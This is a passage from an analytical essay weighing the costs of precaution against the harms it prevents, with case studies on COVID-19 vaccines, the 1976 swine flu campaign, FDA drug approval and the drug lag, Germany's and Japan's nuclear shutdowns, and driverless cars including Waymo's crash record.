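Most of the remaining difference between the estimates depends on how deadly the virus was and how many people would have caught it. In the simulated year without vaccines, 31.4 million people die, or 0.4% of the world's population. If the virus killed 0.5% of those it infected, nearly 80% of humanity would have had to catch it in that year. If it killed 0.2%, the number of infections would have had to be about twice the world's population. The larger estimate therefore requires a fairly high fatality rate, and Ioannidis has argued since 2020 that the true rate was lower than most researchers thought. Watson's estimate also drops to 14.4 million if it is based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths instead of estimates of all excess deaths.

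The higher estimate is probably too high as a forecast, because people who saw deaths on that scale would have stayed at home more. The lower one looks too low given what happened in Hong Kong. When Omicron arrived there in early 2022, most residents over 80 had not had two doses, and about one in 800 of the city's whole population died within a few months, from a variant milder than those of the year before. The true number could plausibly lie anywhere in the wide range between the two estimates. There was undoubtedly a real harm to prevent, because randomized trials had already compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people.

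### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine influenza, and blood tests suggested that about 200 others on the base had caught it. Health officials thought the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Injections began in October, and about 45 million people had received one by mid-December, when the government suspended the programme.

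The pandemic never came, and some vaccine recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis from which most patients recover but some die. In *Guillain-Barré syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, Schonberger and colleagues (1979) estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 extra cases. As with Rezulin's liver failures, doctors noticed the harm because the condition is so rare. Among 45 million people, one would normally expect fewer than about 100 cases in six weeks.

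The 1976 swine flu vaccinations could not have prevented a pandemic, because the virus had already failed to spread beyond Fort Dix in the eight months before they began. About four in five Americans were never vaccinated, and other countries, which ran no comparable campaign, had no epidemic of this virus either. Calling the decision to vaccinate a bad one only because the alarm proved false would be outcome bias. Still, the officials had a cheaper option. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, came to argue that the government should stockpile the vaccine and wait for signs of spread.

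### Which reconstructions to trust

The best way to tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm is to look at a comparison group that the precaution did not reach. Vaccine trials include such a group by design, and the rest of the world became one by accident in 1976, when the United States vaccinated against swine flu. Italy was not such a group for Y2K, because repairs made elsewhere had protected it. Comparing Italy with countries that spent more can still show that some of the spending was unnecessary, but it can't show that the danger was imaginary.

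Simulation from a mechanism is generally the second-best method, though it deserves more trust than a contaminated comparison. It is the only option when a threat is global, as with CFCs, which spread through the whole atmosphere and leave no unaffected country to compare against. It works when researchers have measured the mechanism independently and the model reproduces what happened. The ozone simulations meet both conditions. The COVID-19 estimates meet them in part. Trials measured what the vaccine does, but nobody has measured how people would have behaved in 2021 without it.

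Extrapolation from early trends is the weakest of the three, because false alarms and real disasters often start out alike. Two hundred infected soldiers in a barracks could have been the beginning of a pandemic. Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated that lockdowns and other measures had saved 3.1 million lives in 11 countries by early May 2020. They assumed that without these measures the virus would have kept spreading at its initial rate until it ran short of people to infect. But people avoid each other during an epidemic even without orders, and infections also slowed in Sweden, which never ordered a general lockdown. COVID-19 was a real disaster, but the method would have attributed almost all of the slowdown to the measures however much of it was voluntary.

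If a precaution was effective, an uneventful outcome barely lowers the probability that the threat was real, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, but it doesn't raise that probability either. Anyone who cites the preparedness paradox, including those who use Y2K or the ozone treaty as an analogy for AI, should therefore be able to name the evidence that would show the threat was never real. For the ozone layer, it would have been rising chlorine with no loss of ozone. For Y2K, it would have been unrepaired billing systems that ran correctly with their clocks set forward. For swine flu, that evidence appeared when the summer passed without cases outside the base.

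Russell Alexander, a professor of public health on the government advisory panel that met in March 1976, asked for such a test. He wanted to know what new data would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating the country. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May call this "Alexander's question" in *Thinking in Time* (1986), and the panel never properly answered it. If it had settled on an answer such as "no spread beyond Fort Dix by September", the government would have had a reason to leave the vaccine in storage.

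## Drug approval: evidence on the cost of approving too late and too early

The effects of drug regulation are easier to study than those of the ozone treaty, which can't be compared with a world that had no treaty. Agencies in different countries rule on the same medicines at different times, so researchers can compare patients across countries to see what harms a regulator prevented and what benefits it delayed. Physicians and economists have used such comparisons to argue that the FDA approves drugs too late. Their opponents point to the harm done by drugs it did approve.

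### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

European companies sold thalidomide as a sedative from the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept sending the application back as incomplete, mainly because she suspected that the drug damaged nerves. In November 1961 a German paediatrician linked the drug to babies being born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, including 17 in the United States by the FDA's count.

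President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for delaying thalidomide's approval, but the FDA had never refused the drug. Hooper and Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute (2024), point out that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when news of the birth defects arrived, and they think the agency would eventually have approved it. That is plausible, because companies did not then routinely test drugs on pregnant animals. The delay protected Americans only because Europeans had taken the drug first, which revealed the harm.

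Congress responded with the 1962 amendments to the drug law, which for the first time required companies to prove that a new drug worked. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, the clinical pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna objected that the new rules would not have prevented a thalidomide-type tragedy. This is a fair criticism of the efficacy requirement, since thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it is less fair to the rest of the law. Before 1962, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time, so Kelsey had to keep finding fault with thalidomide's. Richardson-Merrell had also given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, and some of the 17 mothers took them. The new rules made companies file their plans and animal data with the FDA before testing a drug on people, and Wardell and Lasagna themselves credit this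 with largely ending human trials after skimpy animal testing.

### Britain and the drug lag

Wardell then used the comparison with Europe to argue that the United States was approving drugs too late. Wardell (1973) reported in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. In *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, he updated the comparison to March 1979 for nine areas of medicine and found a ratio of three or four to one. Among drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many reached Britain first. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 106th to approve the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. It was the 15th to approve indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug that an American company had developed.

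A count of drugs does not measure how much patients lost. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, conceded the lag but told Time, in *The Drug Lag*, that no other country had a significant therapeutic breakthrough that Americans lacked. Wardell replied with examples. Asthma patients had waited years for four drugs while relying on older ones that were less effective and more dangerous. Some British antidepressants worked no better than American ones but were much safer in an overdose, which matters for patients at risk of suicide. He also argued that two drugs with the same average effect may help different people, so one is rarely an exact substitute for the other.

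Wardell's angriest example was aspirin. In 1969 an FDA reviewer stopped the drug company Squibb from testing whether it prevented death in people who had already had a heart attack. Five years later the government began a $16 million trial to answer the same question, and Wardell wrote in 1979 that if it confirmed the expected benefit, the cost of the delay would prove extremely high. The trial followed more than 4,500 patients and reported its results the next year. Of the patients on aspirin, 10.8% had died, compared with 9.7% of those on placebo. Pooled results from many trials later showed that aspirin does save lives after a heart attack, so Wardell was probably right about the drug. But he was ready to attribute deaths to the delay before anyone knew whether it had caused any, and one large trial was not enough to settle the question.

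### Practolol and the price of a year's delay

The standard example of a deadly lag is the beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. FDA officials had defended their caution by citing one of them, practolol, which had caused serious side effects in Britain. Wardell answered that if American doctors could use practolol "optimally" in heart attack patients, it would save at least 10,000 lives a year. He did not publish his working, but the figure can be rebuilt. The number of lives lost per year of delay is

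N × e × u × (1 − s) × d

where N is the number of people who survive a heart attack each year, e is the share who could safely take the drug, and u is the share of those whose doctors would prescribe it. The share who would have taken a similar drug anyway is s, and d is the fall in the death rate among patients treated.

Only d comes from measurement. In a large American trial of propranolol, a related drug, 7.2% of patients taking it died over about two years, against 9.8% on placebo, a difference of 2.6 points (95% range roughly 0.8 to 4.4). The other values below are assumptions, which anyone who disagrees can replace.

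| | Every survivor treated | Ordinary use | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors per year (N) | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Able to take the drug (e) | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Prescribed it (u) | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Would have had a similar drug anyway (s) | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Deaths prevented per 100 treated (d) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| **Lives lost per year of delay** | **10,400** | **2,000** | **190** |

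The first column roughly reproduces Wardell's figure, so "optimally" must have meant something close to treating every survivor. The estimate in the second column is four-fifths lower because doctors take up new treatments slowly and some patients can't tolerate them. Two thousand deaths a year would still far exceed Rezulin's toll.

The formula doesn't specify which years to count, and for practolol that choice may matter more than anything in the table. The maker had withdrawn the tablets from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s, after they damaged patients' eyes and scarred their abdomens, so British heart patients weren't taking practolol either when Wardell wrote. American doctors could already prescribe propranolol, which the FDA had approved for chest pain, but they lacked strong evidence that it prevented deaths after a heart attack. A Norwegian trial of a third beta blocker,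 timolol, provided that evidence in 1981, and the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors the same year, so the delay between good evidence and approval was a matter of months.

Critics can still argue that the FDA delayed the evidence itself. Wardell describes the agency as essentially closed to heart drugs for a decade, and if it had been more receptive, someone might have run the decisive trial in 1973. If so, the ordinary-use estimate implies roughly 16,000 deaths over eight years. But that figure depends on a guess about when researchers would have run a trial, which is less certain than anything in the table.

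### Which drugs disappeared after 1962

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs the whole market had forgone because of the 1962 amendments. Companies had introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In his simple model, which *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) explains, a larger prescription market in one year leads companies to spend more on research, and more new drugs appear about two years later. The model matched the years before 1962 quite well and predicted 41 new drugs a year afterwards without the amendments. Peltzman therefore estimated that the law had prevented 25 new drugs a year.

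Many of the missing drugs may have been useless, and the law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market. Peltzman anticipated this objection. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing many worthless new drugs before 1962, they would have found out and stopped, and sales would have fallen, but he saw little sign of this. However, when most patients recover anyway, a doctor can't tell from their recoveries that a drug is useless, which is why people run controlled trials.

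Better evidence came from the FDA's review of the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on proof of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31%. If the same share applied to the 41 drugs a year that Peltzman predicted, about 28 of them would have worked. Since 16 appeared, the law would have prevented about 12 effective drugs a year, half of his figure. The true loss could be larger, because many of the 3,443 products were combinations of old ingredients, which may have been less likely to work than new drugs. It could be smaller if the 1950s were an unusually good decade for drug discovery.

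FDA officials claimed that drug research was running out of basic science to exploit, a theory that Wardell compared to Lysenkoism, the crank genetics of Stalin's Soviet Union. Britain can again serve as a control. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and a third in Britain. So something other than American law was making new drugs harder to find, and Wardell was too quick to dismiss that possibility. The law may still explain the further halving in the United States. The comparison is imperfect, since Britain had set up its own safety reviews and British companies also wanted to sell in America.

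### Paying for speed

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave researchers something like an experiment in speeding up drug review. Under the law, drug companies pay the FDA for each review, and in return the agency promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, at first six months for important new drugs and twelve for others. Average review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, by Grabowski and Wang, reports that the most thorough study of review times attributed about two-thirds of the drop to the law.

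Tomas Philipson and three colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews were worth $14–31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at the $100,000 they assigned to a year of life. They estimated that patients lost at most 55,600 life-years to the nine drugs that the agency had approved and that later left the market for safety reasons. The $14–31 billion includes $7–11 billion of extra value to drug companies. Without it, patients gained the equivalent of 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than the estimated loss. *The value of lives lost and extended*, in Bioethics Today, objected that the calculation trades one group's years of life for another's. That is true, but a slower agency would make the same kind of trade with the groups reversed.

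In a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked directly for harm by comparing drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with other drugs. They expected hurried reviewers to miss problems. KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* that FDA staff found mistakes in the data, and that Carpenter corrected them while accusing the agency of mistakes of its own. In the corrected figures, about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (15%) later left the market or received a "black box", the most severe label warning, compared with about 11 of the 226 others (5%).

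With so few drugs, reclassifying a handful of warnings can affect the results. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a longer version of the argument, showed that decisions pile up just before deadlines. In response, *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) reported that with cleaned data and additional controls, the link to safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his employer, though that does not make him wrong. The pattern could also arise without rushed reviews, because reviewers probably take longest over the drugs that worry them, so risky drugs would bunch up near the deadline anyway.

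Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, studied the effect of review speed on 310 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. These drugs had 17,797 reported deaths in their first two years on sale, an average of 57 each. A review ten months shorter was associated with 11% more reported deaths and 12% more serious reactions, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, a federal health research agency. For an average drug, that means about six more reported deaths. If doctors reported only 6% of such cases, as reviews have found for some kinds of drug, the true number would be about 100. A typical drug would then have to save about 100 lives in its ten extra months on sale for the faster review to be worth it. Some cancer and AIDS drugs would easily save that many, but a new heartburn drug would not if four were already available.

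Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports and found no link between review time and serious reactions after allowing for other factors. They did find that Americans reported a larger number of serious reactions to drugs that had been on sale abroad for less time before reaching the United States. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, found the same effect of time on sale abroad, but also that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than those launched first elsewhere. She suggests that companies may bring their best applications to the FDA first.

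Trials miss the rarest side effects, so these are discovered only after patients start taking a drug. During the drug lag, those patients were mostly European, which gave Americans some protection, much as other countries' Y2K repairs protected Italy. When the lag ended, Americans got new drugs sooner and became the first to experience their rare side effects. Congress made this worse because, as the National Academies noted, the first two versions of the user-fee law barred the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval.

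### Vioxx

The estimate by Philipson and colleagues depends on its count of deaths from withdrawn drugs, which was very low for Vioxx. They counted 1,349 deaths, using the FDA's database of voluntary reports. David Graham, the FDA specialist who had studied Rezulin, used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan, to compare heart disease in patients on Vioxx with that in patients on other painkillers. Extended to the whole country, his results implied between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease, of which about 44% would have been fatal. That makes 39,000 to 62,000 deaths, at least 29 times as many as the database held. At the 16 years per death that Philipson's group assumed, Vioxx alone would have led to the loss of between 630,000 and 1 million life-years, several times the gain they attributed to user fees.

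Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, dismissed the deaths Graham estimated as "not real deaths" because they came from a mathematical model. Nearly all the lives that faster approval is supposed to have saved are also model estimates, so it is inconsistent to count those lives but not the deaths.

This does not show that user fees did more harm than good, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx without them. Suppose the law brought Vioxx to market about seven months sooner, which is the part of the average reduction in review time attributed to the law. Vioxx was on sale for 64 months, from May 1999 to September 2004. If the harm was spread evenly over that time and Merck would have withdrawn the drug on the same date regardless, the law accounts for about a ninth of the harm, or 70,000 to 110,000 life-years. That is in the same range as the patients' gains from all the other drugs combined,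 so the net effect could be a gain or a loss.

A longer review could have mattered more if it had uncovered the danger. In March 2000, ten months after approval, Merck received the results of a trial with 8,000 patients, in which heart attacks were about four times as common on Vioxx as on an older painkiller. The company argued that the older drug protected the heart, and the FDA did not change the label until 2002. Because the agency left this evidence unresolved for two years while the drug was on sale, it is hard to be confident that it would have refused approval had it seen the same evidence during review.

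### The invisible graveyard

The economist Alex Tabarrok has made the best-known case against caution. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by FEE, a free-market foundation, he writes that newspapers can find the victims when the FDA approves a bad drug. When it fails to approve a good one, people also die, but "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard." He adds that wrong approvals get corrected and wrong refusals rarely do, an example of the hot stove effect. Strict standards also make trials more expensive, so companies develop fewer drugs. He relies partly on *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), in which Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the usual statistical threshold is much too strict for some deadly diseases, though slightly too lax for some milder ones.

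Much of this argument is right, but deaths from approving drugs too early can also go unseen. Vioxx may have caused 40,000 deaths, but there were only 1,349 reports. Deaths from an ineffective drug are even harder to detect, because the patients would have done better on another treatment but their doctors will attribute the deaths to the disease. Proponents of the argument may treat visible victims as typical because people remember drugs with rare and striking side effects, such as thalidomide and Rezulin.

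Officials may nevertheless respond to the visible cases. In 1974 Schmidt complained that he could not find a single instance in which a congressional committee had investigated the FDA's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of the first genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. He says his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but would not sign, and told him to "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." The agency still approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after receiving the application. The story is good evidence that the supervisor feared criticism for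 approving a drug quickly, but only weak evidence that this fear delayed drugs by years.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA puts far too much weight on avoiding wrong approvals, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, reports that when the FDA and its scientific advisers disagree about a drug, the FDA refuses it far more often than it approves it. The Alliance is an advocacy group, and it chose its five examples of refused or delayed drugs itself. The high refusal rate could be due to excessive caution, or the disputed drugs could mostly be weak ones.

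The congressional record is more mixed than Schmidt suggested. Edward Kennedy opened an August 1974 Senate hearing, where Schmidt was a witness, by setting out both complaints, that go-slow policies kept treatments from Americans and that unsafe drugs still got through, according to the record of the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). His committee had subpoenaed ten FDA reviewers and one former reviewer. According to an FDA oral history, several complained of pressure to approve drugs that they thought unproven or unsafe. By 1979 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, was criticizing the agency for taking 34 months over reviews that the law said should take six, and Wardell counted eleven earlier public inquiries into the problem. Congress passed the user-fee law in 1992. In 2007 it was again investigating approvals. FDAnews'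 *Aggressive 'Culture of Approval' Harms FDA Drug Review Process, Witnesses Say* reports that a former employee told a House subcommittee that supervisors ignored safety warnings to rush drugs to market.

FDA officials in the 1960s and early 1970s had good reason to fear approving a drug more than delaying one. Since 1992 they have also had deadlines to meet and fees from industry, which paid for about half the cost of reviewing new drugs by 2008. Before each renewal of the 1992 law, the FDA writes a letter listing the commitments it will meet in exchange for the fees. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a legal article, notes that industry praised the latest letter. The two pressures may not cancel out, but critics can no longer infer from the agency's incentives alone that it must be too slow.

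### Approving first and proving later

In the late 1980s, AIDS activists pressed the FDA to approve drugs faster. They could do this because they were organized and knew which drugs they were waiting for. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval for serious diseases, which lets a company sell a drug based on an indirect sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company then runs a trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. Critics like Tabarrok recommend a similar approach, so the program is a useful test of whether wrong approvals get corrected.

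Accelerated approval has a mediocre record. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received it between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, and companies had withdrawn ten. Some of the other drugs may yet prove to work, and a dying patient might reasonably take a 43% chance. But for years nobody could tell that patient which drugs would show a benefit. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein from the brain, although nearly all its advisers had judged the evidence of benefit inadequate. The maker stopped selling it in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial.

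Indirect signs can also be misleading. Wardell had complained that Americans got only two new drugs for irregular heartbeats between 1962 and 1975. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide, which suppress the irregular beats that often precede sudden death. Doctors prescribed them to heart attack survivors, naturally assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. In a later government trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Without the trial, neither the doctors nor the patients' families would have noticed the difference.

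These examples are the best argument for requiring trials before approval. A company that can already sell a drug has little to gain from a trial that might show it doesn't work, and patients who can buy the drug have little reason to accept a one-in-two chance of placebo. Requiring proof of efficacy produces knowledge that the market would not, but Peltzman's method counts only the benefit of keeping useless drugs off the market. Doctors use the trial results for decades, including to choose between approved drugs.

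Regulators can require good evidence without requiring a second trial or a slow process. In the 1970s a trial across fourteen clinics found that the drug arabinoside-A cut deaths from one form of encephalitis from 70% to under 30%. The FDA's practice was to ask for two trials, but a second would have meant letting more patients die on placebo to confirm a known result. The agency found a way around its rule and accepted the single trial of about 50 patients, a solution Wardell thought sensible but tortuous. COVID-19 vaccines are a much larger example. *Peltzman Revisited* credits their accelerated approval in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits, but the companies had still tested them against placebo in tens of thousands of people. They saved time mainly by overlapping the stages of testing and by manufacturing doses, largely at government expense, before they knew the results.

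### Who gets new drugs first

The original drug lag has gone. Only 2–3% of new drugs reached the United States first in the 1980s, but 60% did by 1998, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. Britain's lead in the number of drugs available had been shrinking even before user fees. *The drug lag* found that from 1977 to 1987 Britain had 70 drugs that the United States lacked, and the United States had 54 that Britain lacked, a much smaller gap than Wardell had found. It also found that Britain still got drugs available in both countries 1.9 years earlier on average. By the FDA's own count, 34 of the 50 new drugs it approved in 2024 (68%) had not yet been approved anywhere else.

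Officials in Japan now worry about "drug loss", meaning drugs that no company tries to sell there. In 2023 the health ministry counted 143 drugs that Europe or the United States had approved between 2016 and 2020 and Japan had not. For 86 of them, nobody had begun development in Japan. One cause is low and falling official prices, and another is that many new drugs come from small American companies with no staff in Japan. In Europe, a single agency approves most new drugs for the European Union, but each country then negotiates its own price. Patients wait about a year and a half on average after approval, according to drug industry surveys. In some countries, many of the drugs never arrive.

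Tabarrok's argument and the omission bias experiments don't quite fit these cases, because no official has refused to approve a drug. The ministry therefore has no wrong refusal to correct, and a reporter would have no decision to investigate. Still, the Japanese list has the same weakness as Wardell's lists from the 1970s. Nobody can tell how much patients lose by not having the 86 drugs without knowing how many of them work better than what Japanese doctors already prescribe.

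## Nuclear power and driverless cars: what happened when a technology was restrained

When a country closes a nuclear reactor, the lost benefits are much easier to measure than those of a medicine that never became available. Engineers know how much electricity the reactor made, other plants must replace it immediately, and researchers can estimate what those plants emitted. Researchers can make a similar comparison for driverless cars because human drivers use the same streets and the police record many of their crashes.

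### Germany's reactors

Germany had 17 reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. The government took eight older reactors offline almost immediately, and by May it had decided to keep them closed and close the rest by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023. The decision followed mass protests rather than any change in the safety or cost of the German reactors, so economists can treat it almost as an experiment.

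Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning program on hourly records of German power plants, along with demand, weather and fuel prices. They used it to predict each plant's output up to 2017 with and without the nuclear closures. On average, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, of which hard coal replaced 28.5, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Using published estimates of the damage done by pollution from individual plants, they estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They put its total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for those deaths.

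The death toll is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Jarvis and his co-authors' second method, which related readings from pollution monitors to the output of nearby plants, gave a mortality cost of $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths at their value of $7.9 million per life. It counted only people living within 20 km of a fossil-fuel plant, about 7.5% of the population, so it probably missed many victims. The higher figure is also incomplete, since it covers only residents of Germany, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, and wind carries smoke across borders. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year.

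In the journal version of their paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. By then they had data up to 2019, and Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that coal and imports were still filling most of the gap, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

### The accident that did not happen

The phase-out caused these deaths but reduced Germany's risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues valued that reduction, together with the savings on nuclear waste, at $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion if they multiplied the usual estimates by ten. They also asked how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. They assumed the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, which makes 21 years of extra risk. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out costs about $250 billion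 over that time. The highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion, so the chance of a similar accident in Germany would have to be one in three. The lower costs in the published paper would bring that down to between 9% and 25%.

The actual chance was probably far smaller. One cited estimate gives even odds of an accident on Fukushima's scale somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so the chance of one there over 21 years comes to between 0.4% and 1%.

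This is the weakest part of the calculation, because it rests on a handful of accidents in very different reactors. Fukushima's cost may also be a poor guide to Germany's, since most of the radioactive material released there blew out over the Pacific, and Germany has people in every direction. A 2011 study for the German renewable energy industry put the damage from a worst-case accident at around €6 trillion. At a 1% chance, that would roughly justify the phase-out at the lowest published estimate of its cost. But the 1% refers to accidents like Fukushima, and one several times as costly should be much rarer. A government could reasonably pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss, but it would have to be extremely risk-averse to pay this much. Germany would very probably have lost fewer lives by closing coal plants first.

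In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still favoured the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident and know whom to blame for it, whereas nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. The deaths were therefore as hard to see as those from Vioxx, and coal had been burning for so long that many people may have treated its pollution as part of the default.

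### Japan after Fukushima

Japan shut down all its reactors after the accident and replaced them with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, studied the effects of households using less electricity in response. Prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions and much less in others, because regional power companies had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. The economists used this variation to separate the effect of prices from other changes across the country after the earthquake.

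A 2019 working paper on Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident found that people used less electricity where it cost more, and that mortality rose there in very cold weather. It estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 largest cities, which hold about 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be around 4,500. The accident led to roughly 2,000 deaths by the prefecture's official count, nearly all from the evacuation and its after-effects, with radiation causing few or none. The paper concluded that the shutdown killed more people than the accident did. That seems likely, but it depends on extrapolating from the cities to the whole country, and smaller towns may differ in their housing and heating.

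Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found a second way in which the shutdown killed people. The government ran campaigns urging people to save electricity, with different targets in different regions. Deaths on very hot days increased where the targets were higher, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Neither study measures what the shutdown prevented. Restarting the same reactors on the same coast without new inspections could have led to another accident, and the case for a short pause was much stronger in Japan than in Germany. That case weakened as inspections were completed but the reactors stayed idle.

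### The RAND model

For driverless cars, the forgone benefit was at first entirely a forecast. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a simulation for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, to ask whether regulators should allow driverless cars that are only slightly better than human drivers or wait until they are nearly perfect. The number of deaths the cars prevent in a year is

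D × a × s

where D is the number of people who would die without them, a is their share of all miles driven, and s is the fraction by which they cut the death rate per mile. The model varies how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its 500 scenarios. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars are 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars drive 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios.

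The slightly safer cars directly account for hardly any of the difference. If they covered 5% of miles in a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, they would save about 185 people annually. Cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles would save more than 26,000. In the model, an early start brings that later period forward because people can't begin replacing their cars until regulators allow the new ones, and because the cars improve as they drive more miles.

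The model leaves out public anger. Kalra, whose husband was then president of a driverless vehicle company, warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the right policy lay somewhere between early introduction and waiting. Suppose a backlash would keep driverless cars off the road until 2070, so that they saved nobody. By a rough calculation from her figures, early introduction would still save more lives on average than waiting, unless the chance of such a backlash was above about 47%.

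A regulator would also have trouble knowing when a car was 10% safer than human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet that was 10% safer would normally have to drive around 20 billion miles before its death rate showed the improvement with 95% confidence. Human drivers on city streets have injury crashes at hundreds of times the rate of road deaths, so about 65 million miles there would be enough to show a 10% reduction in injury crashes.

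### What Waymo's record measures

Nobody sold cars that were 10% safer in 2020, but Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year and expanded city by city. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is less than Americans drive in an average hour. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but that figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

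Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo made no such correction for crashes in which an airbag opened, and its rate for those is 82% lower than the human rate.

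The human benchmark is fairly easy to beat, though, because it includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. A sober person in a new car would do better than 3.77. The figure of 841 crashes is also based on the assumption that humans would otherwise have driven the same distance, but some passengers would have walked or taken a train, and taxis cover many miles empty.

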